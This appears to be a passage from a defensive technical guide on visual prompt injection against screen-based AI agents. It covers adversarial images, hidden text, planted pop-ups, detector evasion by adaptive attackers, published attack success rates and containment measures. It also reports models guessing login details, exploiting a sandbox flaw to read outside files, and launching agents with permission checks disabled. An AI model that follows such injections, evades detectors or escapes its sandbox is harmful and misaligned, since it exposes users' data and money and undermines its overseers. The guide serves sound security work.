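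Attackers also have simpler options than optimising an image. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) placed harmless-looking icons on screenshots to draw an agent's clicks away from the right button, without needing access to the target model. The placements transferred almost perfectly among 19 models from eight families. Anyone securing an agent that runs a closed model should therefore test it against visible content first.

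### How serious the threat is

Aichberger and colleagues call their patches a serious practical threat because one image can reach many people. If agents became as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. They add, without having tested it, that a patch could make an agent share the post that contains it, so that the attack spreads by itself.

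They also name two conditions for success, which are that an agent must encounter the image and that it must run a model for which the attacker optimised the image. Together with the success rate, these conditions give a rough estimate:

hijacked agents = agents in use × share that encounter the image × share that run a vulnerable model × success rate

Suppose there are 100 million agents, one in 1,000 encounters the image, 1% of those run the model it targets, and the attack works half the time. The attacker then hijacks 500 agents. This result depends heavily on the share of agents running the targeted model, which is especially uncertain for closed models.

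For a single organisation, the third factor is either 0% or 100%, because its agent either runs a vulnerable model or doesn't. If it does, an attacker can download the model, test images on a copy of the page and publish only the one that works best, as Seip and Hein point out. The need for model access then gives no protection, and the need for exact placement gives less than *AgentHijack* suggests. The defender's remaining protection is that a hijacked reply may not lead to real damage, and limits on the agent's actions can make that damage less likely.

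### Running the test

A team whose agent runs an open model, or an adapted version of one, can test it with the same access an attacker would have. Han and colleagues have published their tools for this, as have Seip and Hein. The team should run the test in the same kind of sandbox as a test of readable instructions. It should also score each image on pages that were not used to optimise it, because Aichberger and colleagues' first patches scored 100% on a screen used in optimisation and 0% on every other.

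A fair comparison needs several versions of the same photo:

- The unaltered photo shows how often the agent picks the product anyway. Seip and Hein found that models strongly favoured some products and almost never chose others, so an average for the whole shop is not a good baseline for a single item.
- A photo with random noise of the same strength shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. In *AgentHijack*, random patches did not reliably produce the target text.
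- The optimised photo in other positions shows how much the attack depends on placement.

The tester should take all three of *AgentHijack*'s measurements from the same live runs in order to trace each loss to a particular step. For agents that click on coordinates, *MissClick* (2026) distinguishes failures where the click only has to miss the correct button from those where it has to land in an area the attacker chose. A missed button usually wastes the user's time, while a click on the attacker's button may cost them money.

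Treating images before the model receives them is of limited help. Han and colleagues applied several treatments to every product image and also measured how many harmless tasks the agents could still complete.

| Treatment | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Weak random noise | 81.4% | 90.2% |
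| Strong random noise | 45.7% | 58.5% |

The attacker in this test had not prepared for any of the treatments. Seip and Hein found that compression and blur made their attack much less effective, but that including compression in the optimisation restored much of its effectiveness. A test of a filter should therefore let the attacker adapt to it.

Han and colleagues also replaced the short labels on the page with random ones, such as D7F3C9, at every step. This cut the attack success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents completed only 15.9% of their harmless tasks because the models could no longer name the right item. Models trained to handle random labels might do better, but the attack would need to be tested again on those models.

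With a closed model, a tester can only try images that were made for open models. If none of them steers the closed model, that result applies only to those images and that version of the model, so the tester should keep the images for retests.

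## Detecting injected instructions in a screenshot

A client program can inspect each screenshot before letting the agent act. A detector can read the text in the picture, have a second model classify the screenshot, measure visual features, or compare the pixels with the page's text layer. ScaleGuard compares readings of a picture at several sizes to detect one kind of attack. The detectors below look for injections more generally.

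A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 12 text and image detectors. Its dataset contains 991 malicious passages and 2,022 malicious images from six published attacks, along with 2,707 harmless passages and 948 harmless images. No detector in the main comparison had been trained on attacks against web agents, so the results show how well general detectors transfer to such attacks.

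### Reading the text with OCR

In the simplest design, OCR extracts the text from the screenshot, and a classifier or language model checks it for commands. This works well on explicit instructions. PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a passage contains a malicious instruction, detected 96% of the web-page text from VPI-Bench and flagged only 0.1% of harmless passages. But it detected none of the malicious passages that lacked an explicit instruction, and under 1% of the pop-ups, where other text obscured the command. When Liu and colleagues removed the explicit command from planted forum posts but kept the posts' aim, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

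Those tests gave the detector clean text, but OCR can miss some of the text in a screenshot. Du and colleagues ran OCR on screenshots from the same benchmark and passed the results to PromptArmor. It detected 39% of the instructions in nearly transparent page elements, compared with 92% from clean text. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system that combines OCR with accessibility data, lists low contrast, unusual fonts, overlapping windows and unsupported languages among the causes of OCR failure. OCR also finds nothing in an adversarial patch, because the patch contains no words.

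The delay depends mainly on the OCR program. In Du and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-OCR, a model-based reader, took 79 seconds per screenshot, while the lightweight program Tesseract read two versions of each screenshot in 1.8 seconds. PromptArmor's check added 1.3 seconds.

### Asking a second model

A second vision-language model can check a screenshot's layout as well as its words. In *WAInjectBench*, GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots with pop-ups and 0.3% of harmless screenshots, but none of those with optimised pixels. The text detectors had missed almost all the screenshots with pop-ups. Du and colleagues measured a delay of 14.5 seconds per image, which would add 12 minutes to a task with 50 screenshots.

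The model that runs an agent can also serve as its injection detector. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in both roles on page text, mostly with injections found on live websites. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, it flagged the same injection when its only task was to look for one.

Newer judges are not necessarily more precise. The table shows results on full-page screenshots from *BrowseSafe++*. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates, given that the test set has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

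| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12.5% |

The four general models in the table are small or inexpensive, and larger ones might do better. On page text, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14–15% of harmless pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4–5%, though Opus missed more attacks. These rates are far above GPT-4o's 0.3% in *WAInjectBench*, but that benchmark used different pages. Every harmless page in *BrowseSafe++* is a copy of an attacked page without the injection, so a detector cannot tell the two apart by topic or layout.

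Chen and colleagues trained a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, that has 0.8 billion parameters and takes 0.18 seconds per screenshot. Its text version costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19–181 for leading general models.

A judge can also work while the agent chooses its next action. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to read the user's request, the screenshot and the HTML. The models took 2.2–2.5 seconds per step on a data-centre GPU, less than the agents' 3.6–12.0 seconds, so the checks added no delay. They detected every VPI-Bench attack and flagged 0.2–0.35% of steps in ordinary web tasks.

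The judge reads the attacker's content too, so an attacker can aim an injection at it. When Cao and colleagues added text imitating the guard's verdict to both the HTML and the screenshot, the detection rate of an early version of WARD on VPI-Bench attacks fell from 100% to 17%. Training on similar examples restored the rate to 100%. They acknowledge that WARD may still miss attacks that change pixels without adding instructions.

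### Visual features and SnapGuard

A much faster method converts the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and runs a small classifier on it. Du and colleagues timed one at 0.04 seconds per image. In *WAInjectBench*, such a classifier detected only 3% of malicious images. Training it on one kind of attack sometimes helped it detect others, but in some cases it then flagged up to 20% of harmless screenshots.

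SnapGuard, which Du and colleagues published in April 2026, combines a single visual measurement with OCR and needs no GPU. It first converts the screenshot to greyscale and measures g, how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. It then calculates the variance of these values:

φ = mean of g² − (mean of g)²

If 2% of pixels lie on edges with g = 200 and the rest are flat, the mean is 4, the mean square is 800 and φ is 800 − 4² = 784. If 20% lie on such edges, φ is 6,400. SnapGuard treats values below 4,450 as suspicious because Du and colleagues found that malicious content tends to make a page unusually smooth. They chose this threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless images. However, φ is low for sparse pages in general, and a legitimate login page can also be sparse.

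Next, SnapGuard makes a second version of the screenshot in which it inverts every pixel brighter than 240. Pale letters with a value of 230 differ from a white background of 255 by only 25 levels. After the inversion, the background is 0 and the letters are still 230, so OCR can read them easily. Black letters vanish into the new black background, so SnapGuard runs OCR on both versions and merges the text. The inversion doesn't help with the faintest text. Black text at 2% opacity has a value of about 250, so it becomes 5 on a background of 0 and is as faint as before.

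SnapGuard then searches the merged text for four kinds of wording: prompts to click or interact, requests for credentials, invitations to follow links, and attempts to override the user's instructions. It combines the result with the visual check and blocks the screenshot if the overall risk is too high.

Du and colleagues compared SnapGuard with five image detectors and five text detectors on the 948 harmless images from *WAInjectBench* and 2,185 malicious ones from eight attack settings. On average, SnapGuard detected 66% of attacks, flagged 9% of harmless images and took 1.81 seconds. GPT-4o, the best of the other detectors, detected 55% of attacks and flagged no harmless images. SnapGuard still had a higher F1 score (0.75 against 0.71), which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The F1 comparison favours SnapGuard because 70% of the test images were malicious,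 so false alarms had little effect on the score.

The 9% also averages two different cases. SnapGuard flagged 4% of individual pictures but 14% of screenshots, and a computer-use agent sends screenshots.

| Screenshots containing | OCR and PromptArmor, Du and colleagues | GPT-4o as judge, Liu and colleagues | SnapGuard, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench attacks | 76–78% | 94% | 81–82% |
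| Planted posts | 38% | 93% | 71% |
| Nearly transparent elements | 39% | 78% | 80% |
| Pop-ups | 0% | 75% | 70% |
| Pixels optimised across the page | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| An optimised product photo | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| No attack (false positives) | 0% | 0.3% | 14% |

SnapGuard was the only one of these detectors to catch pixels optimised across a whole page. It flagged screenshots containing an optimised product photo only as often as harmless ones, so its alarms did not help identify that attack.

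### Comparing the pixels with the text layer

Comparing the words visible in a screenshot with those in the page's text layer can reveal a hidden instruction that appears in only one of them. This could catch a command painted into a photo or a transparent button placed over a real one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a verifier that receives the page's document tree, the agent's proposed click and the original instruction. It flags mismatches, such as a click that would land inside an advertising frame.

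Comparing the screenshot with the document tree misses an ordinary malicious comment, because the text is the same in both. An attacker may also control both. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that someone who controls an HTML5 advert can rewrite the document tree to get past the frame check.

Harmless pages also produce mismatches, because product photos often contain words and accessibility data can be missing or out of date. *WebFovea* reports a site that used a custom font to obscure only 3.5% of a line in the text layer, but that 3.5% was the value the agent needed. A detector that discarded every mismatched passage would have removed that value. The comparison also takes at least as long as reading the pixels with an OCR program or model, so it works better as a check before important clicks than as a check on every screenshot.

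### When the attacker knows the detector

Except for the forum posts and the fake verdicts, the detection rates so far come from attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, tested detectors against an attacker who knew how each one worked, though not its internal parameters, and could use its feedback to revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds.

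The pop-ups contained only ordinary requests, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Only the button's destination was harmful, and it did not appear in the screenshot. An attack succeeded if the agent requested a malicious file, typed into a false login page or granted a permission before the detector raised an alarm. The table gives success rates for an agent that received only screenshots. The VPI-Bench column covers just 52 download pages.

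| Detector | VPI-Bench pop-ups | Ordinary-looking pop-ups | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
| Embedding classifier | 82.7% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| WARD, larger model | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |

WARD stopped every explicit pop-up but hardly any of the ordinary-looking ones, even before the attacker adapted. SnapGuard did better at first, but nearly all of its alarms came from its visual check, which reacted to plain backgrounds. Most of its protection disappeared when the attacker changed the background.

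WARD had done much better in Cao and colleagues' own adaptive test, where attackers with ten attempts got past it in only 3–6% of cases. Those attacks had to remain recognisable as malicious instructions, and the same kind of attacker had been used to train WARD. The two results suggest WARD detects malicious wording well but cannot detect a malicious purpose behind harmless wording.

After WARD was trained on the new pop-ups, none of the attacks succeeded, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with the same design for the screenshot agent and 77% for an agent that also received page elements. Before this training, it had flagged 1.1%. A genuine login request and a false one can look identical, so no detector that sees only the screenshot can reliably tell them apart, and the client has to check the button's destination.

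Chen and colleagues also tested the text version of BrowseSafe-Guard against an attacker who could adapt. The detector blocked 95% of the original injected pages. With eight attempts per task, the attacker succeeded in 60% of tasks, compared with 79% when there was no detector. With 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 84% of tasks with the detector and 94% without it. Slowing the attacker down helps a defender who investigates alarms, unless the attacker can practise on a private copy of the detector without triggering any.

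### How false alarms add up

Most screenshots contain no injection, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 screenshot in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of clean screenshots. In a million screenshots, it would catch 95 of the 100 injections and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean screenshots, or about 105 false alarms for every true one.

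With p as the share of screenshots that carry an injection, d as the detection rate and f as the false-positive rate, the general formula is

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless screenshots and its errors are independent, a harmless task with 50 screenshots has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of being interrupted at least once. The next table shows the same calculations for the published rates.

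| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per true alarm | Harmless 50-screenshot tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, larger model | 100% | 0.25% | 25 | 12% |
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 105 | 39% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6.1% | about 650 | 96% |
| SnapGuard | 66% | 14% | about 2,100 | over 99% |

The detectors were tested on different attacks and different harmless pages, so these rows do not rank them. Their errors are also not fully independent. An agent often takes several screenshots of the same page, so false alarms cluster in fewer tasks and interrupt each of those tasks more often.

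The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but data from a deployed browser agent also suggest that most alarms are false. Chen and colleagues started with 1.09 million distinct pages flagged by a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. Three language models, voting twice each, confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of them. The classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if these included every confirmed page, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been correct.

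False alarms can also build up across the comments on a page. Liu and colleagues' combined text detector flagged 2.5% of harmless comments. Pages contained 6.7 comments on average, so it would flag at least one comment on about 15.5% of harmless pages.

Sending only the flagged screenshots to a slower second detector can reduce false alarms. If both detectors had the rates in the example and made independent errors, there would be about one false alarm for every true alarm, and the detection rate would fall to 90%. Real detectors may miss the same attacks, or each may catch attacks the other misses. When Liu and colleagues combined five image detectors and accepted an alarm from any of them, the combination detected 50% of malicious images and flagged 17% of harmless screenshots. Requiring a majority removed the false alarms but cut the detection rate to 1.2%.

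### What to do after an alarm

The client can block the page, mask the suspicious region or ask the user. Blocking is the easiest to automate. Chen and colleagues replaced each flagged page with a notice and let the agent continue. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent completed 91.2% of its harmless tasks, down from 97.9%. Blocking can also serve the attacker. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded against the protected agent, 14 succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page. Some of these 14 aimed to disrupt the task. A rival seller could plant an obvious injection in a review of the kettle to keep agents off the page.

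An alarm can also come too late. In the November 2026 test, SnapGuard often let the screenshot agent click the original pop-up and raised the alarm only on the page that followed. The late alarm still prevented every false login and permission request, but not the downloads, which needed only one click. The client must therefore hold each action until the detector has checked the screenshot that prompted it. If an alarm comes later in a task, the client should also check what the agent has already changed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of 194 successful attacks that altered data or settings, so a finished task does not show that an alarm was false.

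Masking an injected instruction keeps the rest of the page usable, but the client needs its position. OCR gives the position of each word, but a detector that scores the whole screenshot does not. BrowseSafe-Guard scores strips 1,536 pixels high, which is taller than many complete screenshots, so its scores may not help locate the injection. A misplaced mask can hide a price or button the agent needs, and one that is too small leaves part of the instruction readable. The client also has to remove the same words from the text layer and any later zoomed captures. Masking a pop-up in the screenshot does not close it on the page, so the agent may still be unable to continue.

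Asking the user whether to continue works only if the user can tell a true alarm from a false one. At 105 false alarms per true one, people will probably get used to pressing "continue". Almost everyone in the fine-print study accepted the malicious policy, and faint text or an optimised image gives people even less evidence to judge by. A useful warning would show the flagged region enlarged, the extracted words, the action the agent wants to take and the full destination of any link. If nobody is there to answer, the client has to block the action, because an attacker could wait out any time limit after which the agent continued.

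## Judging a model's resistance and limiting what a misled agent can do

A detector will miss some injections, and the model may then follow the planted instructions. Developers train their models to ignore such instructions, and some publish how often attacks still succeed. When an attack succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent can reach and on whether ordinary program code can stop the action.

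### Published test results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives separate results for pre-release tests of computer use and browser use. In the computer-use test, the model operated a graphical interface in 14 scenarios. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario and refined its attacks based on the model's responses. The browser test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Professional testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a program in each test environment checked whether the injection had succeeded.

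Anthropic ran both tests with and without added safeguards. Its prompt injection probes inspect the content that pages and tools return before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions the model proposes. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned before acting.

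| Model | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
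| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 1.93% (5 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 0.09% (1 of 110) |

The models' ranking changes between the tests. Sonnet 5 resisted best in the browser but was close to the worst in computer use. Opus 5's computer-use rate rose from 0.18% to 3.57% with thinking switched off, so a team that disables thinking to save money can't rely on the lower figure.

Auto mode stopped nearly every attack in the browser, while the probes changed little in computer use. The classifier on outgoing actions may have stopped most of the browser attacks, but Anthropic doesn't report a browser test with probes alone. In computer use, too few attacks succeeded against the two best models for any improvement to show, which may also explain part of the difference. The probes are always on in Claude Cowork, the product in the browser test. Developers who build their own agent on the API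 should check which of these layers it will have.

Neither test measures visual injection separately. The browser agents encountered the attacks through screenshots or page reads, and Anthropic gives one rate for both. The computer-use agent works on a graphical interface, so the attacks on it probably arrived in screenshots, but there is no separate result for faint text, image scaling or optimised pixels. Those attacks still need their own tests, even if a model has a low rate in these two.

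A published rate may also partly reflect a different model's performance. When a request sets off one of Anthropic's classifiers for cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers it. In the browser test, this happened in 16% of Fable 5.1's attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of its 29 failures. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 11% of the attempts and failed in 20 of those, or about one in six. Fable 5.1 failed in under 1% of the attempts it handled alone. The comparison is rough, because the attacks that triggered the switch may have differed from the others. Still, Anthropic had already found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7, and an attacker might be able to trigger the switch on purpose. A tester should leave the fallback on and log which model answered.

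Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of several developers' models. It grew out of public attack competitions and contains 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models, across 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These averages combine coding, tool use and computer use. Fable 5.1's rate for computer use alone was 4.1%, so its average understates the risk for an agent that works from a screen. Gemini's 9.2% is also a combined average, not a rate for its computer-use tool. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had them.

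The available statements about newer models are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that its system card has its own injection section. Fable 5.1's rates should not be assumed to apply to Fable 5.2.

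OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card adds that it took fewer potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. Such comparisons are no use for estimating risk, because they would fit a fall from 20% to 10% as well as one from 1% to 0.1%. For the older GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and external content, which is the kind computer-use agents mostly face.

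### How developers train models to resist

Because a language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query, training can only make it less likely to follow a planted instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trains by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

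eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* explains the rest of the cycle. The attacker is itself a language model, and it learns to find injections that unfold over long tasks with many steps. When it discovers a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it and uses the records of the attack to improve monitoring and safety instructions. OpenAI's security chief, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says that the company rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions.

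The agent's score must also depend on whether it finishes the user's task. Otherwise an agent could score well by stopping at every form that asked for personal data, much as OpenAI's Operator did in the fine-print study.

An agent trained this way has practised only on attacks that its training attacker could find, and a stronger attacker may find others. For its coding tests, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on a wider range of attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios as before. Anthropic reports that the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%, although the model had not changed. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically well prepared because it had practised on the test scenarios. That is a fair objection to using 90.93% as a forecast, but the 2.68% also depended on the attacker used. Anthropic reports no such comparison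 for computer use, so the low rates there may partly reflect a weaker attacker.

OpenAI does not expect training to end prompt injection, which it thinks may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

### How to read a success rate

Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction with probability r each time it encounters one. If the encounters are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

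P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At r = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Even at Fable 5.1's computer-use rate of 2 in 2,800, the chance is 51% after 1,000 encounters. An encounter means reading a hostile instruction, which is much rarer than opening a page. A company that runs thousands of agents will reach a given number of encounters sooner than a single user, and the attacker may need only one success.

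The r in this formula has to be a rate per encounter, but published rates often measure something else. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, and OwnYourAI reports that the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 1%. Such an attacker is more dangerous than a single planted comment, so using 1% for r would probably overstate the risk from each comment.

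Repeated attacks on a model are often not independent. In another Gray Swan test, reported by The Decoder, a very strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. They were lower probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and further attempts at the hard ones achieve little.

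Suppose, as an extreme case, that 5% of hostile pages deceive an agent every time and the other 95% never do. An attacker with one page has only a 5% chance of success, even after 100 tries. But an agent that visits 100 different hostile pages has a 99.4% chance of meeting at least one that works. Repeating the same test case many times is therefore a poor measure of the risk to an agent that visits many different pages.

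The September browser results show the same clustering. If Fable 5.1's rate of 2.64% had applied equally to every attempt, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only ten did. A tester needs both the share of attempts that succeed, which describes the average attack, and the share of scenarios with at least one success, which shows how many situations are open to attack.

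A result of zero needs similar care. If an agent resists all n independent attacks, the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the r that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r is approximately 3/n, which is about 1% for n = 300. To show a rate below 0.1%, a team therefore needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

With auto mode on, Fable 5.1 resisted all 1,100 browser attempts. If the attempts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.27%. Failures cluster by scenario, so it is safer to count the 110 scenarios, which raises the limit to 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. The Decoder had earlier reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but in the later test the same model failed in 7 of 110 without safeguards. The earlier result was for Anthropic's own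 software, so safeguards may explain some of the difference.

The user's request also affects an attack's success rate, as it did with the malicious emails in VPI-Bench. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack that worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked it to research the day's emails and check every source about a new-employee process. An average over many kinds of request would have hidden that weakness.

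Comparisons over time are encouraging but call for the same caution. Citing Anthropic's system card of February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two rates equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably the same size as the one in September, where Fable 5.1 failed in two. In coding, results worsened. Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but later models failed in most coding scenarios once Gray Swan improved its attacker. A developer who decided in February that coding agents were safe and screen-based agents were not would have had to revise both conclusions within seven months.

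### Limits on what the agent can reach

Anthropic points out that any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed to injection. The measures below restrict one or both of these abilities. They have to be built into the software around the model, because a warning in the system prompt still leaves the decision to the model. Such warnings did not help overall in VPI-Bench.

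| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account or logged-out browsing | Use of the user's own sessions, messages and saved cards | No order history or saved addresses, and another account to manage | The new account shares a mailbox, folder or card with the old one |
| Sandbox | Changes to the user's own computer | Someone has to move files in and results out | A flaw in the sandbox, or harm done on a website |
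| List of allowed sites | Visits to an attacker's own site | The agent can't use an unfamiliar shop | Redirects, or hostile content on an allowed site |
| Restricted files and network | Reading unrelated files and sending data elsewhere | Separate settings for different tasks | A permitted file contains secrets, or a permitted site accepts uploads |
| Confirmation | Payments and messages the user didn't intend | Interruptions, and a user who must be present | Users approve out of habit or see a misleading summary |
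| Action check without the screen | Actions that break rules set in advance | Writing the rules, and blocked exceptions | The harmful action obeys the rules |

Separate accounts offer the most protection for the least effort. To buy the kettle, the user could open a second shop account that holds only a delivery address and a prepaid card with $60 on it. An agent misled by a planted instruction could then waste the $60 but could not read old messages or spend from the main bank account. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode in its Atlas browser for similar reasons. For tasks that need the user's real account, Tenten, a site for developers, recommends read-only access by default, with separate permission for changes, deletions and messages.

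The separation must hold even if the agent looks for another way in. During Fable 5.1's training, some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and Anthropic found that related behaviour spread to environments held out of training. This happened without any prompt injection, and a weak or reused password would not have stopped it. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training.

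A sandbox is a virtual machine or similar enclosure that keeps the agent's programs and files apart from the rest of the computer. In the *AgentHijack* cases, it would have confined the damage to whatever the developer had put inside. Resetting the sandbox after each task removes altered files and leftover logins, but it can't undo a sent email or a placed order, because those changes are on someone else's server.

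Sandboxes also have flaws. An outside tester saw Fable 5.1 exploit a vulnerability to read files outside its sandbox, then found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. Anthropic also found very rare cases during internal use where the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Developers should therefore keep valuable files off the host machine and store permission settings where the agent has no write access.

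OpenAI explains why checking only a link's first address against a list of allowed sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites have links that forward the visitor elsewhere, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's. The client has to check the new address after every redirect, before it loads anything.

Requesting a web address can also leak data. If the agent puts an account number into the address, the site's operator receives the number even if the page never loads. OpenAI notes that such requests can happen in the background, for example when a browser loads an embedded image or previews a link. A check on the agent's clicks would miss these background requests, but a firewall outside the browser can apply the list to every connection.

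Even a perfectly enforced list of approved sites doesn't keep an agent away from dishonest users of an honest site. The kettle's seller uses the approved shop, which has a form for sending sellers private messages. A misled agent could leak data through that form without ever leaving the allowed domain. Blocking the messaging function is the only sure remedy, but then the agent can't ask the seller about delivery. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode takes this approach for ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, it uses fixed rules to limit or disable features that an attacker could exploit to extract data.

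### Confirmations and checks before an action

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent until the user approves a payment, a message or some other serious step. If Gemini CLI had required confirmation before each tool call, Trail of Bits' attack on the user's calendar would have needed the user's approval.

How much approval requests help depends on how often the user rejects harmful ones. If the agent follows 1% of injections and the user rejects 90% of the resulting requests, 0.1% of encounters end in harm. Over 100 independent encounters, the user's rejections lower the chance of at least one successful injection from 63% to 9.5%. If the user approves everything, the chance stays at 63%. The fine-print study suggests that blanket approval is a real danger.

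Asking the user fewer, more informative questions should help. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI feature called Safe Url that asks only when it detects an attempt to send conversation data to a third party. It shows the user exactly what would be sent and blocks the transfer unless the user explicitly confirms it. Tenten likewise advises developers to show the target, scope and expected change before any irreversible action. The client should take these details from the pending action itself, because a summary written by the misled model may describe the attacker's upload as part of the checkout.

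Software can review actions when no user is available. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode does this, although its published results include the effect of the probes. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently, because the probes inspect incoming content and the classifier inspects outgoing actions. The design makes it more likely that an attack would have to do so but doesn't guarantee it, since a harmless-looking request might get past both.

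OpenAI has a similar feature called Auto-Review. Tenten reports that, in an internal test of computer use, it reduced the rate of unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These results suggest that a review helps most when the underlying model is weak, although the test did not measure injection.

A reviewer that reads the page can be deceived by it too, like the verifier in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. A stricter design keeps the screenshot, the page and the model's explanations away from the check, so text in a product photo can't influence it. For example, before the agent opens a shop's website, the client records what the user wants: one kettle, from this shop, for at most $60, sent to this delivery address. When the agent submits an order, the check compares it with that record and rejects any order that doesn't match.

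Such a check can't work from raw clicks, because a click at (1136, 682) might open a picture or pay for the kettle, and only the screen would show which. It has to examine the form data or the request the browser is about to send, where the item, price and recipient are explicit. That takes work for each shop or program, and a rigid rule will refuse the order if delivery brings the total to $61. The values in the record must also come from the user, because if the agent copies the "correct" price from the page, the seller controls what the check allows.

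Some attacks succeed without breaking any rules. If an altered photo like those in Seip and Hein's experiments leads the agent to choose one seller's $59 kettle, the order will match the user's record exactly. Catching the attack would require comparing the products, which is the job the user gave the agent.

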